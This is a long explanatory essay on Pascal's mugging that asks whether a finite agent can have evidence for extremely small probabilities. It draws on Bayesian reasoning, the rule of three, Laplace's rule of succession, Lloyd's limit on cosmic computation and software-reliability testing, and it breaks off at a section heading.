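# Can a finite agent have evidence for extremely small probabilities, and does that answer Pascal's mugging?

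## Pascal's mugging and the probabilities it turns on

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory. A stranger asks for a small sum, promising an enormous benefit if the target pays or threatening an enormous harm if the target refuses. The target thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but there is still some probability that he is not. If the stake is large enough, the usual method of weighing outcomes by their probabilities favours paying. Few people feel inclined to pay, and the difficulty is to find the step in the calculation that they have good reason to reject. One candidate is the probability that the stranger is telling the truth, because perhaps no agent in a universe of finite age has the data to support a number so small.

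The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for betting on God's existence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prize in Pascal's Wager is eternal life with God, which has infinite value, so any probability above zero makes belief the better bet. A critic of the wager can object to the infinite value, but that objection doesn't apply to the mugging, where every quantity is finite.

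### Five dollars against 3↑↑↑↑3 lives

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the first version in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post that poses the problem for a machine reasoner. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens that, if he doesn't get it, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a computer program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

The arrows are a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced in 1976 for integers too large to write in the ordinary way. Each additional arrow stands for a repetition of the operation one arrow below it. A single arrow is exponentiation, which is repeated multiplication:

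3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, working from the right:

3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation:

3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3) = 3↑↑7,625,597,484,987

3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes in it. A tower of just three threes equals that same 7.6 trillion. A tower of four is a number with roughly 3.6 trillion digits, whereas the number of atoms in the known universe, around 10^80, has 81. Yudkowsky's stranger adds a fourth arrow to get 3↑↑↑↑3, which equals 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3).

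### When refusing is the better choice

Expected utility theorists describe a choice with two sets of numbers. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and a probability function gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the products:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

On this theory, a rational agent picks the act with the highest sum. For someone whose utility is proportional to money, a lottery ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.5, $200 with probability 0.2 and $300 with probability 0.3 is worth $50 + $40 + $90 = $180.

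For the mugging, let c be the cost of paying, N the stake in the same units, and p the target's probability that paying will secure the stake. Assume also that value is linear in the amount promised, so that two million lives count for exactly twice as much as one million. Refusing leaves the target at zero. Paying costs c for certain and brings N with probability p, so its expected utility is pN − c. The target therefore refuses only if

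pN < c, which is to say p < c/N.

A threat works the same way, with N as the loss that paying averts. Strictly, p is the probability that the good outcome follows if the target pays, minus the probability that it follows if the target doesn't. If the stranger would spare everyone regardless, this difference is zero and the target has no reason to pay.

If c = 1 and N = 10^30, the target should refuse only if the probability that the mugger is telling the truth is below 10^-30. Even at 10^-20, paying 1 unit brings an expected return of 10^10. The target should still pay at 10^-29, where the expected return is 10, but should refuse at 10^-31, where it is 0.1. Nobody distinguishes between such probabilities in ordinary life, and someone who is merely "sure he's lying" has not yet settled on either. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, the threshold is too small for anyone to write out as a decimal.

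### Raising the offer until Pascal pays

Two years after Yudkowsky's post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer in *Pascal's mugging*, which he wrote as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back double the money tomorrow. Pascal declines, and declines again when the mugger offers ten times the money, or 100 livres. Asked how likely the mugger is to keep his promise, Pascal says 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, or 20,000 livres. At 1 in 1,000, that offer would be worth 20 livres in expectation, twice what Pascal would hand over. Pascal reasonably replies that his figure applied to the promise of 100 livres, and that he thinks it much less likely that the man would return with 20,000, or even has that much.

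So the mugger stops offering money. He has heard that Pascal maximises expected utility, and that Pascal's utility adds up over happy days of life. Pascal confirms this. His utility function is unbounded, 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, and he doesn't believe in risk aversion or in discounting the future. The mugger now claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" who can grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal assigns a probability of one in a quadrillion (10^-15) to the mugger having such powers, and one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16) to his having them and also using them to keep any promise he makes that night.

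The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, which the mugger calls 1 Util. At a probability of 10^-16, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would exactly break even, since 10^16 × 10^-16 = 1. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, for an expected return of 100 Utils, 99 more than the wallet is worth. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Pascal's probability of one in 10 quadrillion did not protect him, because for any fixed p above zero the mugger can name a reward larger than c/p. If Pascal had said 10^-30 or 10^-300, the mugger could have named a larger reward. Baumann (2009), replying to Bostrom in the same journal, points out that the mugger reveals the reward only after Pascal has committed himself to a probability. The mugger also asks about any promise, "however extravagantly generous", so Pascal gives one number for rewards of every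 size. Pascal had done better with the earlier offer of 20,000 livres, because he lowered his probability when the offer rose. To be safe against every offer, he would need a probability that stays below c/N however large the reward N becomes, and philosophers dispute whether an agent may hold priors that fall with the size of the claim in this way.

### Why the stake can outrun its description

Some formal versions of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, penalise a hypothesis according to the length of a computer program that specifies it. In the best known of these, Solomonoff induction, each additional bit of program halves the hypothesis's prior weight. If people could only name numbers digit by digit, this penalty would grow roughly in proportion to the stake. An arbitrary 31-digit number is about ten times as large as an arbitrary 30-digit number, and it takes about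 3.3 more bits to specify, which reduces its prior weight by a factor of about ten.

Yudkowsky's point was that these measures count a program's length and ignore its running time and memory use, so a very short program can specify an unimaginably large computation. With compact notation, the number of lives at stake can grow enormously while the description barely lengthens. Going from 3↑↑↑3 lives to 3↑↑↑↑3 takes one more arrow. Suppose, generously, that the whole story about the Matrix and its victims needs 1,000 extra bits. Its prior weight then falls by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301. That penalty is severe by everyday standards, but it makes no practical difference when multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3.

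The St. Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713, is a borderline case. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player receives 2^n if the first heads comes on flip n. The payoff doubles each time the probability halves, so every possible length of game adds exactly 1 to the expected payoff, and the total grows without limit. In the mugging, the payoffs grow faster than the probabilities shrink. This causes problems even without a mugger. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, Peter de Blanc proved that if an agent gives some probability to every computable hypothesis and assigns finite but unboundedly large utilities to certain inputs, its expected utilities are undefined. Such an agent cannot compare paying with refusing, because neither act has a defined expected utility.

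### Credence, chance and evidence

The p in these calculations is a credence, the target's degree of belief in a claim. Philosophers distinguish credence from chance, a probability that belongs to a process in the world whatever anyone believes about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a radium atom, which has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. On the usual view, that probability would be the same if nobody had ever heard of radium. Physicists can estimate such a chance by observing many atoms. The mugger's claim seems different, because he either has the powers or does not, and there is no population of Operators of the Seventh Dimension to count. A target can still ask how often strangers keep extravagant promises. That does look like a frequency, but it is not obvious that the credence should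 match it.

In standard expected utility theory, the mugger's probability is an ordinary real number, so it is not infinitesimal in the strict sense, though people often call it that. An infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. A target with an infinitesimal credence would be safe, because multiplying it by any finite stake gives another infinitesimal, which never reaches c. A real credence of 10^-30 doesn't give this protection, because multiplying it by a stake of 10^30 gives 1.

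Evidence changes a credence by way of Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The prior is the credence before taking some evidence into account, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) the ratio is P_H(E)/P_~H(E), and the rule comes to this:

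posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* gives a medical example. A screened population has one sick patient for every four healthy ones. Sick patients are three times as likely as healthy ones to turn a tongue depressor black. If a patient's depressor turns black, the odds that the patient is sick are (1 : 4) × (3 : 1) = 3 : 4. The probability that the patient is sick has risen from 1 in 5 to 3 in 7, or about 43%.

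Bostrom's mugger appeals to the same rule. He concedes that his word is not conclusive and asks Pascal to count it as slight evidence, along with his pale face and black clothes. Suppose a real Operator is a thousand times more likely than an ordinary liar to talk and look this way. With c = 1 and N = 10^30, the target's probability must then start below 10^-33 to finish below 10^-30, since odds and probabilities are nearly equal at this scale. A target who starts at even odds would instead need evidence against the claim that is more than 10^30 times as probable if the mugger is lying as if he is telling the truth. Two people who agree on every likelihood ratio can still end up on opposite sides of the threshold if their priors differ enough, and Bayes' rule does not determine which prior to use.

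Vann McGee argued in 1999 for an upper limit on utility, which would also resolve the case. If no outcome is worth more than some amount B, a credence below c/B is enough to refuse every offer. But Bostrom's Pascal says his utility is unbounded, and for an agent like him the question is whether evidence about probabilities can justify refusal by itself.

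## The argument that a finite agent lacks the data

For evidence to justify refusing, it has to put the mugger's probability below the threshold c/N, which is 10^-30 when the cost is 1 and the stake is 10^30. Perhaps nobody can have such evidence, because a number that small needs more data than any agent could collect in a universe of finite age. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

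1. A probability claim is well founded only if the agent's evidence can tell the stated number from its neighbours.
2. Telling a probability p from zero, or from 10p, takes about 1/p observations.
3. An agent in a universe of finite age has at most some number M of observations.
4. The mugging turns on probabilities far below 1/M.
5. So no well-founded probability of that size is available to the agent.

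The neighbours of p in premise 1 are zero and about 10p. Near the threshold, a difference of this size decides whether the target should pay, so evidence that fits p and 10p equally well doesn't help him decide.

Premise 2 comes from statistics. An event with a one-in-a-million chance happens about once in a million trials, so someone who has watched a thousand trials without seeing it can't tell whether its chance is one in a million, one in ten million or zero. Premise 3 doesn't specify M, but however large M is, the mugger can name a stake N larger than cM, which puts the threshold c/N below 1/M.

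Premise 4 is about this threshold, and the target's own credence may be much higher. Bostrom's Pascal settled on a credence of 10^-16. He could not have checked that figure himself, because an eighty-year life contains only about 2.5 billion seconds, but an observer who had made one observation per second since the Big Bang would have about 4 × 10^17, which is enough. To refuse the mugger's final offer, Pascal would have needed a credence below 10^-18, and even that observer would have too few observations to check it.

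The conclusion follows only if the "observations" in premises 2 and 3 cover every kind of evidence that premise 1 allows. Most of the disagreement about the argument is about whether they do.

### Related arguments on LessWrong

The argument doesn't seem to have a standard published statement, although parts of it come up in discussions of the mugging on LessWrong. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, one reader objected that anyone who can imagine a stake of 3↑↑↑↑3 can just as well imagine a probability of 1/3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky answered that "we can't just set the probability to anything we like" and have to calculate it. Like premise 1, this requires the number to have some basis. But Yudkowsky had in mind a calculation from the length of a computer program, which needs no observations.

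Yudkowsky returned to very small priors in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). In his example, a poorly dressed stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, or 10^(10^100), for five dollars, and the person he asks gives the offer a probability below 10^-(10^100) of being genuine. The stranger then snaps his fingers, and a giant silhouette of him appears in the sky. With a prior that low, the person should apparently still believe that the offer is bogus, which looks like a good reason not to have such a prior.

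Another LessWrong post, *Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?*, defends the tiny prior. It argues that if the mugger claims to come from a finite world big enough to hold n people, the target should give that world a prior of about 1/n or less. This is because the target knows nothing about the world's size, and the standard statistical prior for a quantity of unknown scale falls in proportion to 1/n. On this view ignorance is enough to support a very small probability, whereas under premise 1 ignorance is a reason to withhold one.

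In an aside on sufficient evidence, the same post replies to the objection about the silhouette. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule gives

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

Even if P(H) is 1/3↑↑↑↑3, one observation can make H nearly certain, provided the prior probability of that observation was about as low. Suppose someone could draw a random integer between 0 and 3↑↑↑↑3, and drew a 7. The prior probability of drawing a 7 was about 1/3↑↑↑↑3, but on seeing it they would reasonably believe they had drawn a 7.

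A commenter replied that no observation is that improbable, because any observation could also be the product of noise. If it takes b bits to describe what the agent sees, random input would produce it with probability 2^-b, so P(E) is at least about 2^-b times the probability that the input is random. To get P(E) down to 1/3↑↑↑↑3, the agent would need a sensory record whose length in bits is about the logarithm of 3↑↑↑↑3, which is still an unimaginably tall tower of exponents, just one level shorter than 3↑↑↑↑3 itself. The universe is too small to hold such a record. Somebody who seems to have seen a 7 come up should therefore conclude that their senses, memory or reasoning have failed. The post's author answered that the noise hypothesis gives no reason to prefer one action over another, so a tiny probability could still determine the decision.

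The commenter's point rests on the finite size of the universe, but it limits how far evidence can raise a credence, while the numbered argument is about whether evidence can support an extremely small credence at all. If the commenter is right, an agent who starts at 1/3↑↑↑↑3 will never learn otherwise, and for learning he might as well have started at zero. The two starting credences still differ in an expected utility calculation, because 1/3↑↑↑↑3 multiplied by a stake of 3↑↑↑↑3 is 1.

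### What makes a probability well founded

By a strict standard, a probability is well founded only if somebody has checked it against a frequency. A factory that claims a failure rate of one bulb in a thousand can test 100,000 bulbs and see whether about 100 fail. Premise 2 is hard to deny by this standard, because observed frequencies are the only evidence allowed and rare events take a long time to observe.

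Premise 1 is much less plausible on this standard. A juror may be 90% confident that the defendant is guilty even though nobody has tried the same case a thousand times. If a credence needs a matching frequency, the juror's 0.9 is as badly founded as the target's 10^-30, and the age of the universe is irrelevant. The target can at least count the strangers who have promised fantastic rewards and observe that none of them kept their promise. That count puts an upper limit on how often strangers in general keep such promises, but it is weak evidence about the rare stranger who might be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension.

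A looser standard is calibration. A person is well calibrated if about 90% of the claims she holds with 90% confidence are true, and likewise at other levels of confidence. The claims can be about anything, so she needs a long record of judgements but doesn't need a population of Operators. The LessWrong essay *Infinite Certainty* argues that anyone who is 99.99% confident that 2 + 2 = 4 is in effect claiming that they could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. It adds that people who say they are 99% confident are not, in practice, right 99% of the time.

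The mugger in Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* makes a similar complaint. When Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has magic powers at one in a quadrillion, the mugger remarks that Pascal must be very sure of his ability to tell a liar from an honest man. If Pascal judged one stranger every second, he would need about 32 million years to judge a quadrillion. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, also on LessWrong, takes the example to what seems to be the physical limit, with a person who makes one statement every Planck interval (about 5 × 10^-44 seconds) from the Big Bang to the present without a mistake. Even that record would only support an error rate of about 1 in 10^61.

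So premises 2 and 3 look strong if "well founded" means "shown by a record of calibrated judgements", and 10^61 is a very generous value for M. Premise 1 is easier to resist. The test in *Infinite Certainty* is about what a person could do, and people can have an ability they haven't shown, just as a new die can be fair before anyone has rolled it. A long record is good evidence of calibration, but premise 1 would require a separate record at every level of confidence, which assumes that nothing else could be evidence of calibration at that level.

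The most permissive standard counts everything the agent knows, including theory. Premise 1 is most plausible in this form. If all of a person's evidence fits 10^-20 and 10^-30 equally well, she has no good reason to state one rather than the other. But premise 2 now looks false as a general claim. The chance that a fair coin lands heads 100 times in a row is 1/2^100, or about 8 × 10^-31. Nobody has watched 10^30 runs of 100 flips, but anyone with evidence that the coin is fair and that the flips don't influence each other can get this figure by multiplication.

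A defender of the argument can reply that we have a tested theory for coins but none for how often Operators visit dark alleys. This seems right, but it is a different argument, because the target's difficulty would then be the lack of a relevant theory at least as much as the lack of time to collect observations. Solomonoff induction gives a prior to every hypothesis that a program can express, although no computer can calculate that prior exactly. The 1/n rule gives only relative weights, which add up to infinity. *Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* turns them into probabilities by adding one piece of evidence, that the mugger's world simulates a universe the size of ours. Neither rule needs anything like 1/p observations. People who think that rationality requires one of these rules will say that the mugger's probability is well founded, while people who see the rules as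 conventions will say that the target still has no evidence for it.

### Tiny probabilities and infinitesimal ones

The full title of *Pascal's Muggle* describes its priors as infinitesimal, but 10^-(10^100) is an ordinary positive real number. A strictly infinitesimal credence, unlike a tiny one, would protect the target from any finite offer. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue, and in it Pascal tries something like this by offering a range of probabilities from "infinitesimally above zero" to one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger asks what "infinitesimally above zero" means and requests a lower bound that isn't zero.

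Philosophers have a use for strict infinitesimals. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) gives the example of a dart whose exact centre is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. The probability that it lands in a strip 1/n as wide as the board is 1/n. The vertical line that divides the board in half lies inside such a strip for every n, so the probability of hitting the line must be smaller than 1/n for every n, and no positive real number is that small. Yet the dart could land there. Many philosophers accept the principle, called Regularity, that a rational agent gives credence 0 only to what she regards as impossible. To preserve Regularity, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis suggested in 1980 that credences can be hyperreal numbers. The hyperreals, which Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s, include both the real numbers and infinitesimals.

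Easwaran argues that hyperreals have more structure than credences can have. He assumes that an agent's credences depend on the physical facts, and that real numbers are enough to describe those facts. Some function must then take a complete description of the physical world, an agent and a proposition, and return the agent's credence in that proposition. If the credence is hyperreal, the function turns real inputs into hyperreal outputs. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, which is the usual foundation for mathematics minus the axiom of choice, can't prove that any such function exists. The proof needs an additional axiom, which asserts that certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them.

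Easwaran finds it implausible that the link between the physical world and belief is that complex. Even Turing's halting function, which no computer can calculate, is well defined within Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. He concludes that nobody has a hyperreal credence in an ordinary proposition, meaning one that people can state without mentioning hyperreals or something equally complicated. He accepts that the assumptions about physics and the mind are open to dispute, but thinks a critic should have reasons to reject them beyond a wish to keep Regularity.

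Easwaran discusses an example from Timothy Williamson that makes the extra structure easier to see. Someone starts flipping a fair coin every second forever, and one second later starts doing the same with another fair coin. The late coin seems exactly as likely as the early coin to land heads every time, since the two runs differ only in when they begin. It also seems exactly as likely to do so as the early coin is to land heads on every flip after its first, since those flips happen at the same moments. But the early coin is twice as likely to land heads on every flip after its first as it is to land heads on every flip. If all these comparisons hold, the probability of landing heads every time equals twice itself, so it must be zero. An agent with infinitesimal credences must therefore give up one of the comparisons. Easwaran thinks that the agent may have no opinion about which run is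 more likely, and that using hyperreals imposes a ranking anyway.

Premise 1 is similarly a complaint about numbers that are finer than whatever lies behind them. But Easwaran's argument against hyperreals doesn't apply to tiny real numbers. Functions that return 10^-30 pose no difficulty in set theory. One of his examples of an ordinary proposition is that the first 739 flips of a coin all land heads, which for a fair coin has a probability of about 3.5 × 10^-223. He also allows that people can have credences without storing a number for each one, for instance because they are committed to treating equal areas of a dartboard alike. So a finite brain can have a credence far smaller than 1/M. Easwaran's argument doesn't settle whether the brain has evidence for that credence, which depends on its data and theories.

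### Three ways to continue from the conclusion

Even if the argument works and the target has no well-founded probability as small as the mugging needs, he still has to decide whether to pay, and the conclusion alone doesn't settle that. In a chapter on Pascal's Wager, Hájek and Jackson treat zero, infinitesimal, extremely low, imprecise and undefined probabilities as separate cases, and the target has a similar range of options.

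The target of the mugging could refuse to lower his credence below the data bound, which is the smallest upper limit on an event's probability that a record of trials without the event can support. For M trials, the bound is roughly 1/M. If M is 10^61 and he keeps his credence at or above 10^-61, a promise of 10^80 happy days is worth at least 10^19 days in expectation, and he should pay. But keeping his credence that high goes beyond the numbered argument. A record that supports "at most 10^-61" fits 10^-70 and zero just as well, so he needs a further reason to treat an upper limit as a lower limit.

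He could instead set the probability to zero, on the grounds that his evidence doesn't distinguish it from zero. Then no finite stake would persuade him. The mugger in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue objects by asking whether every metaphysical possibility should have a probability above zero. This is close to Regularity, and Easwaran argues that the usual arguments for Regularity fail. An agent can regard it as possible for the dart to land on the line and still give that outcome credence 0. But the dart gets zero because every positive real number can be shown to be too high, and nobody has shown this for the mugger's powers. Under Bayes' rule, a credence of zero also stays at zero unless the agent learns something she had given a probability of zero, so even the giant silhouette might not change the target's mind.

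Finally, he could answer with a range instead of a single number, as Hiller and Hasan's Pascal does. At the top of Pascal's range, 10^-16, an offer of 10^30 happy days is worth 10^14 days, while near the bottom it is worth almost nothing. Paying therefore has the higher expected utility at some probabilities in the range and refusing has it at others, and the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility doesn't settle which he should do. This is why the mugger cares so much that the lower bound is above zero. If Pascal's lower bound were 10^-40, the mugger could promise 10^41 happy days, and handing over the wallet would have the higher expected utility at every probability in the range.

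## How small a probability a record of trials can support

According to premise 2, distinguishing a probability p from zero, or from 10p, takes about 1/p observations. Statisticians have exact versions of this claim. They take a record of n trials in which an event never happened and calculate which values of p are compatible with it.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial has the same chance p of producing the event, and that no trial affects another. One trial passes without the event with probability 1 − p, so all n trials pass without it with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to reject any p that would make such a clean record less than 5% probable. The largest p that survives satisfies

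(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can therefore put a 95% upper limit of 1% on the risk of a death in the next one. The limit rises to 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%, so it stays within a small multiple of 1/n even at these higher confidence levels.

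Premise 2 conflates ruling out probabilities well above p with ruling out zero. A record of about 0.3/p trials without the event is enough to rule out a probability of 10p. But no such record, however long, can rule out zero, because an event with zero probability would never appear in it. Only an occurrence of the event can rule out zero, and an agent needs about 3/p trials for a 95% chance of seeing one.

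A single occurrence still leaves the probability vague. After one event in N trials, according to *First time seeing a rare event*, a 95% interval for p runs from about 0.1/N to 4.7/N, so its top is 47 times its bottom. A precise estimate takes many events. In n trials the expected number of events is np, and for rare events this number typically varies by about √(np) from one record to another. The relative error d is √(np) divided by np, or 1/√(np), which gives

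n ≈ 1/(p × d²)

If an event has probability 10^-30, an agent needs about 3 × 10^29 trials in which the event never occurs to rule out a probability of 10^-29, about 3 × 10^30 trials to have a good chance of ruling out a probability of zero, and about 10^32 trials to estimate the probability to within 10%.

### Laplace's rule and the prior behind it

A 95% limit is not a credence, and the target of the mugging needs a credence to calculate an expected utility. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession supplies one. Laplace assumed, as Zabell (1989) sets out, that the trials are independent and that all values of p are equally likely before the first trial. After n trials without the event, Bayes' rule weights each value of p by (1 − p)^n. The probability of the event on the next trial is the average of p under those weights, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

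∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. In a passage quoted in the blog post *The sun always rises?* (2009), he dated the start of history to 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, ago and gave odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. Peter Gleeson notes in an article on the rule that Laplace added that this probability is unreasonably low for anyone who understands why the sun rises.

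With n = 0 the rule gives 1/2, so someone who had never met a mugger and took the rule literally would think the first one as likely as not to be able to keep his promise. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object to the uniform prior on similar grounds, because it places half the probability on values of p above 0.5, which hardly anyone believes about an event that has never happened.

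They work with a wider family of priors, the beta distributions. A Beta(a, b) prior acts like a memory of having already seen the event a times in a + b trials, and after n clean trials it gives the next trial a probability of

a/(a + b + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where a and b are both 1. Statisticians also use smaller values of a and b to represent ignorance, and the probability after a clean record shrinks towards zero as those values do. Winkler and colleagues consider a new X-ray contrast agent that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit at 1.8%. With the same data, symmetric "ignorant" priors can give a limit anywhere from 1.8% down to as near zero as one likes. Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior that uses what radiologists know about the old agent, which causes a reaction in 0.15% of patients. From the same 167 patients,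 one such prior gives an upper limit of 0.11% and a probability of 0.022% for the next patient.

After n clean trials, Laplace's prior gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m trials will also be clean. This falls towards zero as m grows, so the prior gives zero probability to the claim that all future trials will be clean, however large n is. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes a different rule, proposed by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane in 1932, that lets a universal generalisation have a positive probability.

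A simple way to get this result is to put part of the prior on p being exactly zero. Suppose an agent gives that hypothesis a prior of 1/2 and spreads the other half evenly over all values of p. After n trials without the event, the probability that p is above zero is 1/(n + 2). If p is above zero, Laplace's rule gives the event a 1/(n + 2) chance of occurring on the next trial. The agent's credence in the event is therefore 1/(n + 2)², which is about 10^-30 after 10^15 such trials.

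The agent reached 10^-30 with only the square root of the number of trials that premise 2 requires, but this was mostly because of his prior, so the case is only an apparent counterexample. If p were 10^-16, a clean record of 10^15 trials would have a probability of about 90%, so the record barely favours zero over 10^-16. His prior, however, gave exact zero a weight of 1/2 and all the positive values below 10^-15 a combined weight of less than 10^-15. Somebody with a different prior could reasonably keep a credence of 10^-16 after seeing the same record.

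Caution is also not a good reason to use the data bound itself as the credence. Winkler and colleagues describe how Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, tested positive for a genetic disorder in an experimental screening programme. About 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative before her, with no false positives. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. Since the disorder affects only one baby in 250,000, using this limit as the actual rate implies that Casey's chance of having it was below 2%. Using their best estimate of the rate, 1/14,000, the chance was about 5%. The high estimate was cautious about the test but made the baby look healthier than the evidence suggested. A high probability is not obviously the safe choice for the mugger's target either, since it would lead him to hand over his wallet.

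### From one trial a second to 10^120

The table applies the rule of three to some possible values of M, the number of observations in premise 3.

| Trials | Number | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| One a second for 80 years | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 × 10^-9 |
| One a second for the age of the universe | 4.4 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^-18 |
| One every Planck interval for the age of the universe | 8 × 10^60 | 4 × 10^-61 |
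| One for each operation the universe could have performed | 10^120 | 3 × 10^-120 |

Neither of the records made at one trial a second can support a probability anywhere near as small as 10^-30. At that rate, an observer would need about seven trillion times the age of the universe to put a 95% upper limit of 10^-30 on a probability.

The figure of 10^120 comes from Seth Lloyd (2001), in *Computational capacity of the universe*. A theorem in quantum mechanics says that a physical system with average energy E, measured above its lowest possible energy, needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a fully distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. More energy therefore allows more operations per second. Lloyd estimates the energy of all the matter within the horizon, the region from which light has had time to reach us, as the density of matter ρ times c² times the volume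 (ct)³, where c is the speed of light and t is the age of the universe. Multiplying by t and dividing by ħ gives

number of operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10^120

Lloyd drops small factors such as 2 and π, so his figure of 10^120 operations is only meant to have roughly the right number of zeros. It is a ceiling on the computation that all this matter could have done since the Big Bang. Noticing that nothing happened in a trial takes at least one operation, so 10^120 is also a ceiling on M. Memory would not lower that ceiling. Lloyd estimates that the matter can hold about 10^90 bits, which is too few to store a separate result for each trial, but a running count up to 10^120 takes only about 400 bits.

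An agent on Earth could collect only a tiny part of this. By Lloyd's deliberately high estimate, all the computers built by 2001 had together performed about 2 × 10^31 operations, just about enough to count the 3 × 10^30 trials that a limit of 10^-30 requires.

Even 10^120 trials could not support a probability as small as 1/(3↑↑↑3), since a tower of only four threes is already far larger than 10^120. If Lloyd's estimate were too low by a factor of 10^120, the limit would fall to 3 × 10^-240, which is still far larger than 1/(3↑↑↑3). So premise 4 is safe for the stakes in Yudkowsky's version. For a stake of 10^30, whether the premise holds depends on how many trials the agent can collect in the time available.

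### Failure rates that engineers cannot test

Engineers face this problem with much less extreme probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the standard requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. This isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. But by the rule of three, a record that supported so low a rate would need 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

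In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system that must have no more than a 10^-9 chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10^10 hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing ten copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114,155 years, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years. An estimate based on a single failure would still have a large statistical error, and the systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten.

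They also examined a popular shortcut, in which programmers fix bugs one at a time, measure how much the failure rate drops after each fix, and extrapolate the trend. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs gives tiny numbers much faster, but the result is valid only if the programs fail independently, and in experiments they didn't.

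One of Butler and Finelli's calculations shows that the number of trials matters more than the number of years. If a system received only one input a day, and engineers could run each test in a tenth of a second, they could expect to finish in 1.32 years. But a flight-control system processes at least ten inputs a second, so the chance of failure on each input has to be tiny, and testing can't be shortened in this way.

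Littlewood and Strigini asked what an engineer can predict from failure-free running. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant average rate and that, before the test, every possible rate is equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is then

t₀/(t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives 1/2, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for another 10^9 hours is about one in a million. To have an even chance of running that much longer, it must already have run for 10^9 hours without failing.

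An engineer can reach a lower probability of failure by starting with a more favourable prior, but that prior needs its own support. Littlewood and Strigini considered someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting another million hours. In their most favourable example, this person had to believe before the test that the program had a 46% chance of lasting that long, so the test raised the probability by four percentage points.

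Regulators responded in different ways. The guidelines for avionics software gave up on a numerical requirement for software errors and called for good practice instead. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry said that nobody should assume a failure probability below 10^-4 per demand for safety-critical software, however good the software looked. The British rule resembles the option of keeping one's credence at or above the data bound. It makes sense for a reactor, where the mistake to fear is being too confident that nothing will go wrong.

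### Watching 10^33 protons at once

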